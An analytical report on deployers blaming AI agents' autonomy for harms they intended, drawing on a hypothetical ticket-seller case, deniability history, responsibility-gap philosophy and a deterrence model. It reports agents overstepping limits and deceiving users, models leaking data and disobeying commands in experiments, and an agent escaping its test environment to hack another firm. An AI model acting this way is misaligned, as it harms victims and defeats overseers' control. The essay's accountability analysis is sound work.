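# Blaming AI autonomy for harm that a deployer intended

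## What it means to blame an AI's autonomy for a harm

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by using tools or accounts, for example to send messages, run code or place orders, and chooses the intermediate steps itself. When an agent harms someone, the people who deployed it can say that it acted on its own. This claim, the autonomy defence, attributes the harm to the system rather than to the people who built or deployed it. The claim is sometimes true, but someone who intended the harm would make it too.

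Suppose that a ticket seller, Northgate, has an AI agent that manages its prices and promotions. Over a holiday weekend the agent opens thousands of accounts on a rival's website and reserves seats that it never pays for, so that the rival's concerts all show as sold out. The rival traces the accounts to Northgate. Northgate replies that the agent acted on its own and that the company is as shocked as anyone. At least four histories could lie behind that reply:

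- A sales director ordered the damage. The instruction was to tie up the rival's seats, and the agent worked out how.
- The director set a target and left the method open: take a third of the rival's weekend sales, by whatever route. The director expected something ugly and preferred not to hear what.
- Nobody wanted any damage, and nobody took any care. Northgate gave the agent the power to open accounts, set no limits and tested nothing.
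- Northgate tested the agent, restricted its access and watched what it did, and the agent still found a route that no competent person in the trade would have foreseen.

Northgate's reply is consistent with all of these cases. Even under a direct order, the agent chose the accounts, the seats and the timing. If the director only set a target, it is literally true that nobody told the agent to reserve any seats. Northgate has said who chose the steps, but hasn't answered the rival's question about who wanted the result.

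### Sorting the four histories

Northgate is the deployer, the party that puts an AI system to use and sets its task, access and limits. The EU's AI Act uses the word in nearly the same way, though the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page excludes people who use a system for private, non-professional purposes. It makes sense to count a lone swindler who uses an AI agent as a deployer too, because he can blame the agent's autonomy just as a bank or an army can.

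The agent acts for Northgate much as an estate agent acts for a landlord, whom lawyers would call the principal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies this comparison to machines but adds a third party, the developer, who also limits what the agent will do. Autonomy is how much the agent does between one human decision and the next. The deployer sets much of this by deciding what the agent may do without asking, so a deployer that blames the agent's autonomy for a harm is blaming something it largely chose.

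The main terms for the cause of a harm are misuse, misalignment and malfunction. Misuse means that a person intended the harm and used an AI system to cause it. Misalignment means that the system pursued aims or methods that neither its developer nor its deployer wanted. Malfunction, the broadest term, means that the system failed to work as designed, whether or not it had anything like an aim.

Other definitions of misuse are narrower because they depend on what the developer intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), counts it as misuse when a user instructs a system to do harm against the developer's intent. The AI Act defines misuse relative to the purpose the provider intended. But a state might build its own system in order to do harm with it. These definitions would not count that as misuse, because the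 use would match the developer's intent, so the better test is what the person behind the harm wanted.

By that test, the order is plainly misuse, and so is the open target if the director expected and wanted the damage. If the director only took care not to find out, the nearest term is wilful blindness, which many legal systems treat like knowledge. The careless launch and the unforeseeable result are harder to tell apart, because the agent may have behaved identically in both. They differ in Northgate's conduct, which was negligent in the first and blameless in the second. In either case, the agent's behaviour is misalignment if it hit on fake reservations as a way to raise sales, and malfunction without any aim if a bug made it resubmit test bookings all weekend. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call harm unintentional when the operator did not seek it,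 but leave open whether the operator is responsible for it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes misalignment risks as ones that occur despite good human intentions. This definition is reasonable, but it means that calling an incident misalignment also implies that the people involved had good intentions.

### What hangs on the label

In Krook's analysis of mostly English law, a user who orders a crime through an AI agent is liable in the ordinary way. If the agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful task, nobody may be liable (a "responsibility gap"), because the user had no criminal intent, the developer did not foresee the act and the AI is not a legal person. A firm that orders a crime and passes it off as misalignment may therefore escape liability.

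The remedies also differ, which is why Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor has bad intent. Developers address misuse by restricting access to dangerous capabilities and monitoring users. For misalignment, they try to supervise training better, and they treat the model as an untrusted insider in case training fails. If Northgate's director ordered the attack but everybody accepts that the agent was misaligned, engineers will retrain a model that did what it was told, and the director will still have access to it.

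False claims of autonomy can also distort incident counts, which researchers use in part to judge which AI risks are growing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, includes a rule for deciding whether a harm came from intended use or misuse. Coders look at the use that led to the harm, and they record misuse even if the system worked as designed. The rule is sensible, but coders can apply it only to what the reports show, and in a case like Northgate's, much of that information would come from Northgate. If coders accept a false autonomy claim, they count one incident too few under misuse and one too many under loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers those two risks in separate chapters, with loss of control under malfunctions. A few misclassified cases among 1,901 would hardly matter, but consistent errors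 in one direction would, especially among the rare severe incidents.

A company that sells a model to others would often rather hear that a customer misused it, while a deployer in trouble would rather blame the model. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, collect examples of AI companies moving responsibility onto users, and argue that whoever frames the cause of a harm shapes which remedies get priority. If the developer and deployer are separate companies, each has a reason to contradict the other. That check disappears when one body both builds and deploys the system, as AI laboratories and some armed forces do. A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that talk of models "going rogue" is convenient for such companies because it plays down human responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to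 AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry, having found that people assign more of the causation to an intermediary with agency and autonomy.

### Plausible deniability

Governments had a version of this excuse, called plausible deniability, long before they had AI. Someone responsible for an act has plausible deniability if they can credibly deny having ordered it or known of it. The idea took its classic form in NSC 10/2, a US National Security Council directive of June 1948. It told the CIA to plan covert operations so that, if they came to light, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them", as quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*.

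The doctrine of plausible denial was originally meant to shield the country. In 1975 a U.S. Senate committee under Frank Church, investigating plots to kill foreign leaders, found that officials had stretched the doctrine to hide the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. Subordinates kept their superiors half-informed so that the superiors could deny things. The committee warned that the doctrine also encouraged euphemism, so a president could convey a wish without stating it, or miss what his own officials were hinting at.

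The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* includes a case similar to Northgate's open target. In August 1960 President Eisenhower voiced strong concern about Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese leader, at a council meeting. The committee thought it likely that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, took this as authority to have Lumumba killed, though other officials gave testimony against this conclusion. The report also records testimony about the plots against Fidel Castro from Richard Helms, a senior CIA official. Helms said he never received a direct order to assassinate Castro but fully believed that the agency was acting within its authority.

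After a long investigation, the committee could not determine at what level anyone had authorised the plots. A president may have approved them and been successfully shielded by denials, or control may have been so poor that an agency could plan a killing without express authority. The committee held each president ultimately responsible in either case, which is one way to keep a lack of proven authorisation from serving as an excuse.

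In *Grey is the new black*, the historians Cormac and Aldrich (2018) distinguish a state's deniability from that of its leaders, who can blame "rogue elephants" lower down. They argue that many famous denials fooled hardly anyone. American newspapers discussed the training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. In 1964, British officials had a separate class of "deniable" operations, for which there might be arguable evidence of British involvement but ministers could still feasibly deny it in Parliament. Such denials were still useful, partly because they let both sides avoid pressure to escalate. An autonomy defence that few people believe may likewise protect a deployer, as long as nobody can disprove it.

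### What a machine adds to a human go-between

A subordinate, a contractor or a proxy militia can already stand between a principal and a harm. An AI agent differs most plainly in that nobody can frighten it into telling the truth. Helms may have been an unsatisfying witness, but senators could question him under oath and he had something to lose. A hired saboteur may trade testimony for a shorter sentence. An AI agent can produce an account of what it did, but it faces no penalty for a false one, and Krook points out that even if someone punished one instance of a model, the user could open a new chat window. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, adds that such an agent has no associates or communications network to trace, although investigators can at first trace its lineage to a laboratory and a deployment.

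This advantage is smaller than it looks, because software keeps records. A full log of the director's instructions would be better evidence than anyone's memory, so a director who wanted to avoid blame might have been safer giving a contractor spoken instructions. But the victim usually doesn't hold the log. As Chocron and colleagues describe the common arrangement, a vendor hosts the model and records each call against an account, the operator controls the prompts, tools and surrounding software, and the victim sees only the damage. When an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the attack's origin emerged only once the two companies' separate investigations connected. An operator that runs a model on its own machines holds all the evidence.

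An agent's behaviour is also hard to predict, which a deployer can use as an excuse. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the blamed cause. Depending on the model, between 18% and 33% of runs ended in the same mistake as the original incident, compared with no more than 1% when the blamed cause was removed. At those rates, nobody can say what a single run will do. But if each run has an 18% chance of harm and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run in twenty is about 98%. The 18% is an average over many tasks, so the risk for any particular task could be much lower or higher. A deployer could therefore make a harm nearly certain by running an agent many times, and still truthfully say that nobody could have predicted which run would cause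 it.

Real failures are now common enough that a false report of one sounds ordinary. METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. In experiments for Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), models leaked sensitive information to competitors and often disobeyed direct commands to avoid such behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised online actions by agents in August 2026, which Scientific American covered under the headline *AI agents went rogue again*. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 involved no attacker; the agents did their assigned tasks but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that the live site also used.

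Those figures need some care because Wang and colleagues checked each report against the most detailed source they could open, which could be the company's own post-mortem. The check caught a headline that attributed the deletion of a Swedish television show's finished season to an AI agent, when the broadcaster's investigation attributed it to human error. It would not catch a lie in a company's post-mortem. Rebuilding an incident shows that the named cause can produce the harm, but not that it did so in the original incident.

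An AI agent gives a deployer worse cover than a person would, for two reasons. First, a militia or a contractor often has grudges and interests of its own, which make it somewhat more plausible that it acted alone, whereas Northgate's agent pursues ticket sales only because Northgate gave it that task. Second, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that alignment training will often lead an AI to refuse a malicious principal. The risk of refusal probably pushes a deployer who wants harm to set an open-ended goal instead of ordering the harm explicitly, and an open-ended goal leaves less evidence anyway.

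### When the deployer thought of the excuse

An autonomy defence can be strategic, opportunistic or sincere, and the difference is mostly one of timing. A strategic excuse is planned before the harm. Northgate's director gives the job to an agent because the agent will be easy to blame, keeps the instructions vague and arranges for the logs to expire early. An opportunistic excuse is devised afterwards, when the rival complains and Northgate needs an explanation. Careless firms have an incentive to blame the agent because it makes their negligence look like bad luck. In that case the excuse hides a lack of care rather than an intent to harm. A sincere excuse is one that the speaker believes.

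Northgate's chief executive may sincerely but wrongly blame the agent, not knowing what the director typed. The director's planned excuse may be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Where an investigator should look also depends on when the excuse was devised. A plan made in advance should leave traces from before the harm, in the choice of system, the wording of the task, the permissions and the record-keeping settings. An improvised excuse is more likely to change between the first internal message and the press statement.

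How much this matters depends on facts that researchers can check. For it to matter much, people would have to find it easier to ask a machine to do something wrong than to ask a person or do it themselves, and judges, customers and foreign governments would have to blame a deployer less when a machine carried out the act. If deployers really use this pretext, there should be cases with proof, not just suspicion, that the deployer gave the instructions or knew of the danger before the harm. Investigators would also need records good enough to tell Northgate's four histories apart. Without them, nobody can say how many incidents now counted as AI slipping out of control began with somebody asking for them.

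## Theory: why autonomy can serve as an excuse, and when the excuse pays

Northgate's reply works as an excuse only if people accept that a machine's independence reduces the responsibility of whoever deployed it. Philosophers have argued over that idea since the 1990s, and some think it is sometimes correct. A deployer who wants to avoid blame only needs a judge, a customer or a rival to be unsure about it.

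In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable when computers do harm. Many people build a program, so no single person seems to be at fault. Everyone expects software to have bugs, so a harmful bug looks like a natural hazard. Companies assert ownership of their software but disclaim liability for it. Finally, people blame the computer. Nissenbaum thought they did this easily because computers had taken over tasks from people in positions of responsibility, who would previously have been blamed. People who have found one explanation for an injury also tend to underrate anyone else's part in it. Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet helps to cause a death but doesn't intend it.

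People who know how programs work can still blame computers for errors. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male undergraduates majoring in computer science, and 21% of them consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. That is about six students, too few to show how common the view was.

The bullet comparison fits a program whose author wrote every step. An AI agent that chooses its own method is a harder case.

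### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that the excuse is sometimes sound comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has four steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do. The operator answers for a machine that runs to specification, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't.
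3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules by which it acts. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do, even in principle.
4. So nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be justly responsible for them.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up such machines, so the gap will keep widening. One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

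Matthias's argument is weak in the move to its last step, as two of his footnotes show. In one, he grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but he calls this a different point, though it may be the main point for the person who was harmed. In the other, he considers statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, and sets it aside because a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors. But people who do dangerous things are often responsible because they have this kind of knowledge, as a deployer would be if it kept running an agent it knew to be error-prone until the agent did harm.

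The third step also fits many current AI agents only loosely. Matthias attributed the unpredictability to learning during operation, but many of today's agents run on a model whose parameters stay fixed between releases, and their behaviour varies because of chance and circumstance. Anyone who kept the model version and the instructions can rerun the task and see how often the harm recurs. A deployer can learn about the risk in the same way before launch, which makes it harder to plead ignorance.

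Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the problem sharper by removing the element of accident. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. The machine has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, and a human pilot who acted on them would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow then looks for somebody to put on trial:

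- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, an autonomous system is one that can make choices its programmers never predicted. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison holds for existing weapons. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, punishing the officer means punishing someone for a choice he didn't control.
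- The machine can't stand trial in any meaningful sense. Punishment has to make its object suffer, and the suffering must be real enough that people would feel they had wronged a machine that turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for each death in it, so it is wrong to deploy a weapon that leaves nobody responsible. A state that cites this responsibility gap to excuse a killing relies on part of his argument but omits his conclusion that the state was wrong to deploy the weapon.

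Both arguments also assume that the humans are innocent. Matthias's lift company wanted a faster lift, and Sparrow's officer never wanted anybody to bomb prisoners. Neither argument would help Northgate's sales director if the director ordered the fake reservations, because the director would have knowingly chosen the result. The director could benefit from the responsibility gap only if others wrongly believed that the director hadn't chosen it.

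### Deploying is itself an act

The usual reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody decided to deploy the system, and that this decision was as free and informed as any other. In 2019, Johannes Himmelreich argued against the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. A commander may not control which target the weapon picks, but does control whether to launch it. Similarly, Northgate's director controlled whether an agent had the power to open accounts on other companies' websites.

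Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, partly because holding someone responsible covers several practices. People can demand an explanation from a company without first showing that it deserves punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) take the problem more seriously but also divide it into four gaps. On their account, a public body can have a duty to explain itself even when no one is to blame.

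Armies and courts have practical versions of the same reply. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already assigns responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further and propose that the holder of a prestigious office accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, even with no other link to its actions. This would sometimes punish a volunteer who did nothing wrong. It would also make the autonomy defence largely ineffective, because someone would have accepted responsibility in writing before any harm occurred. In ordinary business, US law can hold a principal liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it, as Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based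 agentic systems*.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports the reply better than it supports him. He observes that children in combat make real choices, so their commanders don't fully control them, yet they are too young to be punished fairly. That seems to leave no one responsible for what the children do. But international criminal law makes it a war crime to recruit children under fifteen or use them in the fighting. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of doing so, without needing to work out who was responsible for each shot a child had fired.

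If Northgate tested, restricted and monitored its agent, then it acted responsibly in deploying it, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for what followed. This can happen without AI too. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, and society bears the loss. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then does harm, no deployer is left to hold responsible. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. But a living deployer could try to make an agent look ownerless, and seizing the agent's funds would not by itself reveal who deployed it.

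Himmelreich argues convincingly that somebody can nearly always answer for the decision to deploy. But the director who ordered the attack on the rival would then answer for taking a risk with an agent, and people usually punish risk-taking less than intended harm. A guilty deployer can therefore agree with Himmelreich, apologise for deploying the agent too hastily, and receive a lighter punishment than they would for intending the harm.

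### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's responsibility behind a process. In their first example, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but wants to avoid the anger of those who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote for abolition. When the teachers complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

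In their definition, a party launders its agency when five conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It arranges for something else, such as a person, a process or a machine, to be part of the cause of what happens there.
3. It credits that thing, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. The arrangement and the credit together obscure how much the party itself caused.
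5. As a result, it fails to give an adequate account of events for which it is responsible.

The third condition is easy to meet with software. The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) notes that vendors sometimes sell decision systems as free from human bias, and says this claim is often a lie because the systems learn from biased human decisions. The fifth condition does the most to separate cases that qualify from cases that don't. Suppose another chair also wants the subject gone and expects the committee to vote that way, but appoints it because she thinks departments should govern themselves. She owes her colleagues only an explanation of why she set up a committee, and she can give it truthfully.

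Rubel and colleagues apply the test to Facebook, among other companies. In 2017 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica found they could target advertisements at users who had described themselves in their profiles as "Jew hater". Just over 2,200 users had done so, too few for an effective campaign, so the system suggested adding people interested in the "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. After ProPublica published its findings, Facebook explained that algorithms had built the categories from what users typed. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said Facebook had never intended or anticipated this use.

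Rubel and colleagues accept that Sandberg's statement was no doubt true, but they still count the case as laundering. In their view, Facebook owed the public an explanation of why it had built an advertising system that ran with so little human checking, a choice that saved it labour costs. They answer the objection that Facebook may have been merely negligent by saying that it laundered whatever degree of agency it had.

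Agency laundering is a much wider category than deliberate misuse with a pretext. It includes the scheming chair, who wanted the result and planned the cover, but also Facebook, which nobody suggests wanted to help antisemites find an audience. If Northgate launched its agent carelessly and then talked only about the agent, that would be laundering, although nobody there wanted the damage. If Northgate tested the agent well and then published what it had tested and why, the fifth condition would not be met, even though a machine did the harm. An outsider therefore can't use the concept to determine whether a harm was intended. The two department chairs look identical to anyone who can't see their motives. The concept is more useful as a guide to what a deployer's answer should contain, namely the deployer's own reasons for the task, the access and the limits it chose.

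The third condition also applies in an unusual way to the autonomy defence. A deployer vouches for its system's reliability before the harm, at least by using it, and then stresses how unpredictable the system is afterwards. Both claims may be sincere, but a company that knew enough early on to call the system unpredictable should not have vouched for it.

Rubel and colleagues also argue that a deployer can exploit a responsibility gap even if no such gap exists. They take up another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet that learns to gallop and runs into a child, and suppose that the manufacturer never fully tested whether it could knock over a toddler. If the manufacturer replies that machine learning is opaque and that nobody could have anticipated the injury, its appeal to a responsibility gap is itself the laundering. They leave open whether real gaps exist, but the manufacturer gains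 as long as its listeners think there might be one, and a respectable academic literature arguing for gaps makes that easier to believe. Experiments can test how much less, if at all, people blame a deployer when a machine directly causes the harm.

### Blaming the operator and blaming the machine

People can also take the blame for what a machine does. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in complex automated systems and their press coverage, including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner. She found that responsibility could fall on a human who had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at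 the expense of the nearest human operator, whether by accident or on purpose.

In Elish's cases a person takes the blame for a machine, and in the autonomy defence the reverse happens, but both benefit the people who designed the arrangement and are neither the operator nor the machine. Which way they push the blame probably depends on what they need to protect. A company that sells the technology will want it to look sound, so it has reason to blame the operator. Northgate sells concert tickets and can replace its agent within a week, so it has reason to blame the agent. Northgate could also prepare both excuses. It might employ a junior analyst to approve several hundred of the agent's actions an hour, so that if nobody accepts that the agent acted alone, Northgate can produce a log with the analyst's name in it.

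In 2023 families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that physicians had approved. The company denied wrongdoing. It said that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers had made every coverage decision, rather than claiming that the algorithm had acted on its own. If reviewers did make every decision, they are the people to ask about the denials. But if they could seldom depart from the tool's output in practice, they would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they barely controlled. The case is unresolved.

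Killoran and Park (2026) open their opinion article in the journal PNAS, *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, with that lawsuit and argue that writers on technology have been too quick to dismiss blame aimed at machines. They agree that AI systems can't be morally responsible, and they warn that "autonomous decision-making" can become a defence. But in their view, the idea of the computer as scapegoat dates from rule-based programs, whose bugs an investigator could find and trace to a person. Modern systems are opaque, and when the public blames one, the blame may carry information about what went wrong.

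Killoran and Park sort complaints about AI systems into three kinds. People who say that they don't know how the system works, or that it "just did it", point to a lack of transparency. People who say that the system overruled them point to an institution that took authority away from humans. Outright condemnation, such as the complaint that a system put lives at risk, suggests that the design or deployment broke a firmly held norm. Killoran and Park want institutions to use these complaints as a guide to which designers, deployers or regulators to investigate.

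Killoran and Park's scheme is useful for complaints that arise independently of the deployer. An analyst at Northgate who protested that the software wouldn't let her reject anything would be giving investigators good evidence of a crumple zone. The scheme works less well once the deployer has spoken. If Northgate announces on the first day that its agent acted alone, many people will blame the software because of that announcement, and the scheme would send investigators to look for a fault in the software's transparency. If the director ordered the attack, the software had no such fault. The article doesn't deal with this problem, though Killoran and Park could reply that their scheme is meant to start an investigation of people, which would also uncover the director's role.

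### When the excuse pays

The philosophical dispute doesn't address what a deployer could gain by blaming the AI's autonomy. The following model, which uses invented numbers, is this report's own illustration and not a published result.

Suppose that a deployer can cause a harm that would bring it a gain of G, and that it will blame the AI afterwards. Investigators prove intent with probability q, in which case the deployer pays a penalty P. Otherwise everyone treats the harm as an accident, and the deployer pays a smaller penalty A. Both penalties include fines, damages and anything else the deployer loses as a result. The expected profit is

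G − (1 − q)A − qP,

which is above zero when

q < (G − A)/(P − A).

If G = 10, A = 5 and P = 40, the threshold is 5/35, or 1/7. The deployer then profits on average from doing the harm and blaming the machine if investigators would prove intent less than about 14% of the time. Without the excuse, a deployer whose intent was plain would lose 40 to gain 10.

| Gain G | Accident penalty A | Intent penalty P | The excuse pays if the chance of proof is below |
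|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 40 | 14.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 75 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 40 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | never |

Raising the penalty for accidents from 5 to 7.5 lowers the threshold nearly as much as raising the penalty for intended harm from 40 to 75, which roughly halves it. This is because a deployer near the threshold expects to face the accident penalty six times out of seven and the penalty for intended harm only once. Increasing the punishment for disguised attacks deters little if hardly anyone can prove one, though legislators who are angry about such an attack will be tempted to do it.

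If A is at least as large as G, a deployer can't come out ahead by causing harm and blaming the AI, even if investigators are weak. Strict liability, which makes a deployer pay for harm regardless of fault, raises A, while California's AB 316 directly bars defendants from pleading that an AI acted autonomously. But honest deployers pay A as well. A rule that makes deployers give up only what they gained from the harm avoids most of this problem. It sets A equal to G and leaves a firm whose agent really did malfunction where it would have been without the malfunction. Northgate would hand over its extra weekend sales whether or not it had intended them. The rule is harder to apply when the gain is a lasting lead over a competitor or an advantage on a battlefield, because such gains are hard to measure or take back.

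The model also shows why a deployer would rather set a target than give an order. An order to tie up the rival's seats might leave a message that investigators would find a third of the time, which would make the order unprofitable on average at these penalties. A demand to take a third of the rival's sales by any means would be profitable on average if it led to proof of intent only one time in twenty. The agent may find a harmless way to meet the vague target, or no way at all, which reduces the expected profit. But the deployer doesn't pay a penalty in those cases, so the threshold stays the same.

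### What an observer can infer

Now take the position of someone who hears a deployer claim that its AI malfunctioned. Suppose that pretexts occur at a rate of d per year and true malfunctions at a rate of m, and that the two look alike from outside. Then the share of malfunction claims that are pretexts is

d/(d + m).

If deployers blame AI autonomy for one true malfunction and one intended harm a year, half of their claims are false. If true malfunctions rise to nine a year and intended harms stay at one, only 10% are false. More real misalignment therefore makes the same lie easier to believe and safer to tell.

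The same change weakens evidence of intent. Suppose investigators recover a deleted message of a kind that is nine times as likely to turn up after a pretext as after a real malfunction. If pretexts and malfunctions are equally common, the message makes it 90% likely that the harm was intended. If malfunctions are nine times as common as pretexts, it raises that probability to only 50%.

More malfunctions can also overwhelm investigators. Suppose a regulator can fully investigate one malfunction claim a year and always finds the truth when it does. With two claims a year, a false one has a 50% chance of being exposed, which is far above the 1/7 threshold, so the excuse isn't worth making. With ten, the chance falls to 10%, and the excuse becomes worth making. Any deployer who notices this and makes a false claim too lowers the chance of exposure for the rest. The regulator's budget would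 have to grow with the number of claims to keep the temptation constant.

Investigators have to connect the agent's action with a person before they can ask about intent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this the problem of thin identity. In their example, a man lets an AI model speed up his home internet connection. The model creates seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to his home because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change. The man is innocent, but a guilty person could give the same account. Each added layer of agents creates another point at which investigators can fail to trace the action to a person, which lowers q even if every surviving record is accurate.

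As true malfunctions become more common, they also have an opposite effect that may be as important, because everyone learns to expect them. Early deployers could say that nobody had foreseen such a thing, but after hundreds of published incidents, a deployer who gives an agent wide access and sets no limits has had plenty of warning. The claim that the agent malfunctioned becomes easier to believe but excuses less, because a foreseeable malfunction is a form of negligence. In the model, this raises A, the accident penalty. If courts respond to the nine malfunctions by raising it from 5 to 7.5, the threshold drops to 7.7%, and a deployer with a 10% chance of exposure no longer profits. Whether a wave of real failures helps liars therefore depends on whether penalties for carelessness rise enough as failures become more common.

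### Incompetence, repetition and half-belief

The model treats the loss from an accident, A, as fixed, but admitting to having lost control of an AI agent can change how customers and insurers judge the deployer. Northgate might lose little, since people will still want concert tickets. A company that sells AI agents to banks might lose more than it gained from the harm, in which case it would do better to blame an operator. Some deployers may even profit from looking unable to control a powerful system, if investors pay more attention to its power than to the loss of control. A therefore varies a great deal between deployers, and those with little reputation for competence to lose should be more likely to use the excuse.

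Using the excuse repeatedly is riskier than the one-off calculation suggests. With the original penalties and a 10% chance of proof, a single use has an expected profit of 1.5. If a deployer uses the excuse twice, and proof of either case leads investigators to reopen the other, the chance of at least one proof rises to 19% and the two uses together have an expected loss of 3.3.

Repeated malfunctions expose a lying deployer even without proof, because his malfunctions keep benefiting him. Suppose that one in ten deployers who report malfunctions is lying, and that malfunctions are always profitable for a liar but only one time in five for an honest deployer. After one profitable malfunction, the chance that the deployer is lying is about 36%. After two it is 74%, and after three it is 93%. These figures assume that malfunctions are independent, but real ones aren't. An honest firm that rewards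 its agent for sales will see the same profitable misconduct repeatedly until it changes the reward. But a firm that leaves the reward unchanged after the second time begins to look like a deployer that set an open target and preferred not to know how the agent met it.

The model also assumes that the deployer wants people to believe the excuse. The historians Cormac and Aldrich found that many famous denials fooled hardly anyone, and they argue that leaders have come to embrace this "implausible deniability" and the ambiguity it creates. In early 2014 soldiers in unmarked uniforms took control of Crimea, and Vladimir Putin described them as local self-defence forces. Few foreign governments believed this, and within weeks Putin acknowledged that Russian servicemen had been there. The open secret gave other governments a reason to hesitate and also showed Ukraine that it was facing Russian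 forces.

A deployer might want the same from an AI agent. If the rival ticket seller is fairly sure that Northgate ordered the attack but can't prove it, the rival may be afraid to compete for the next festival, which also benefits Northgate. If everybody had believed the excuse, Northgate would have gained only one weekend's sales.

In such a case, almost all observers may think that the harm was intended while the chance of proving it, q, stays close to zero. In the model, suspicion harms the deployer only if it leads to proof, and it increases G for a deployer who wants to intimidate.

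## Experiments on people who delegate: do they ask for more wrongdoing when a machine carries it out?

The calculation of when the excuse benefits a deployer left out the deployer's conscience. Most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, which keeps some of them from doing profitable harm. If using a machine makes people feel less dishonest about requesting wrongdoing, more of them will request it, even if investigators are no worse at proving intent. Economists and psychologists have tested this by giving volunteers a chance to earn more through selfishness or lying, and varying who or what carries out the act.

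### Human go-betweens

The research started with an experiment that had no intermediary. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. The dictator could take $6 and leave the other player $1, or take $5 and leave $5. According to Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, 74% of dictators who saw these amounts chose the equal split. In another version, dictators saw only their own payoffs. Half the time the $6 option was bad for the other player, and half the time it was better for both. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button for free, but 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6.

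Dana and colleagues called this kind of uncertainty moral wiggle room, because it lets people act selfishly without seeing themselves as unfair. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 such decisions, 40% of people avoided the information, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result. Northgate's director set a sales target and preferred not to hear how the agent met it, much like a dictator who doesn't click to see the information.

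Spiekermann suggests that some of these people may sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they are unsure how their choice will affect others. A deployer who sets a vague target might likewise believe that he has done nothing wrong.

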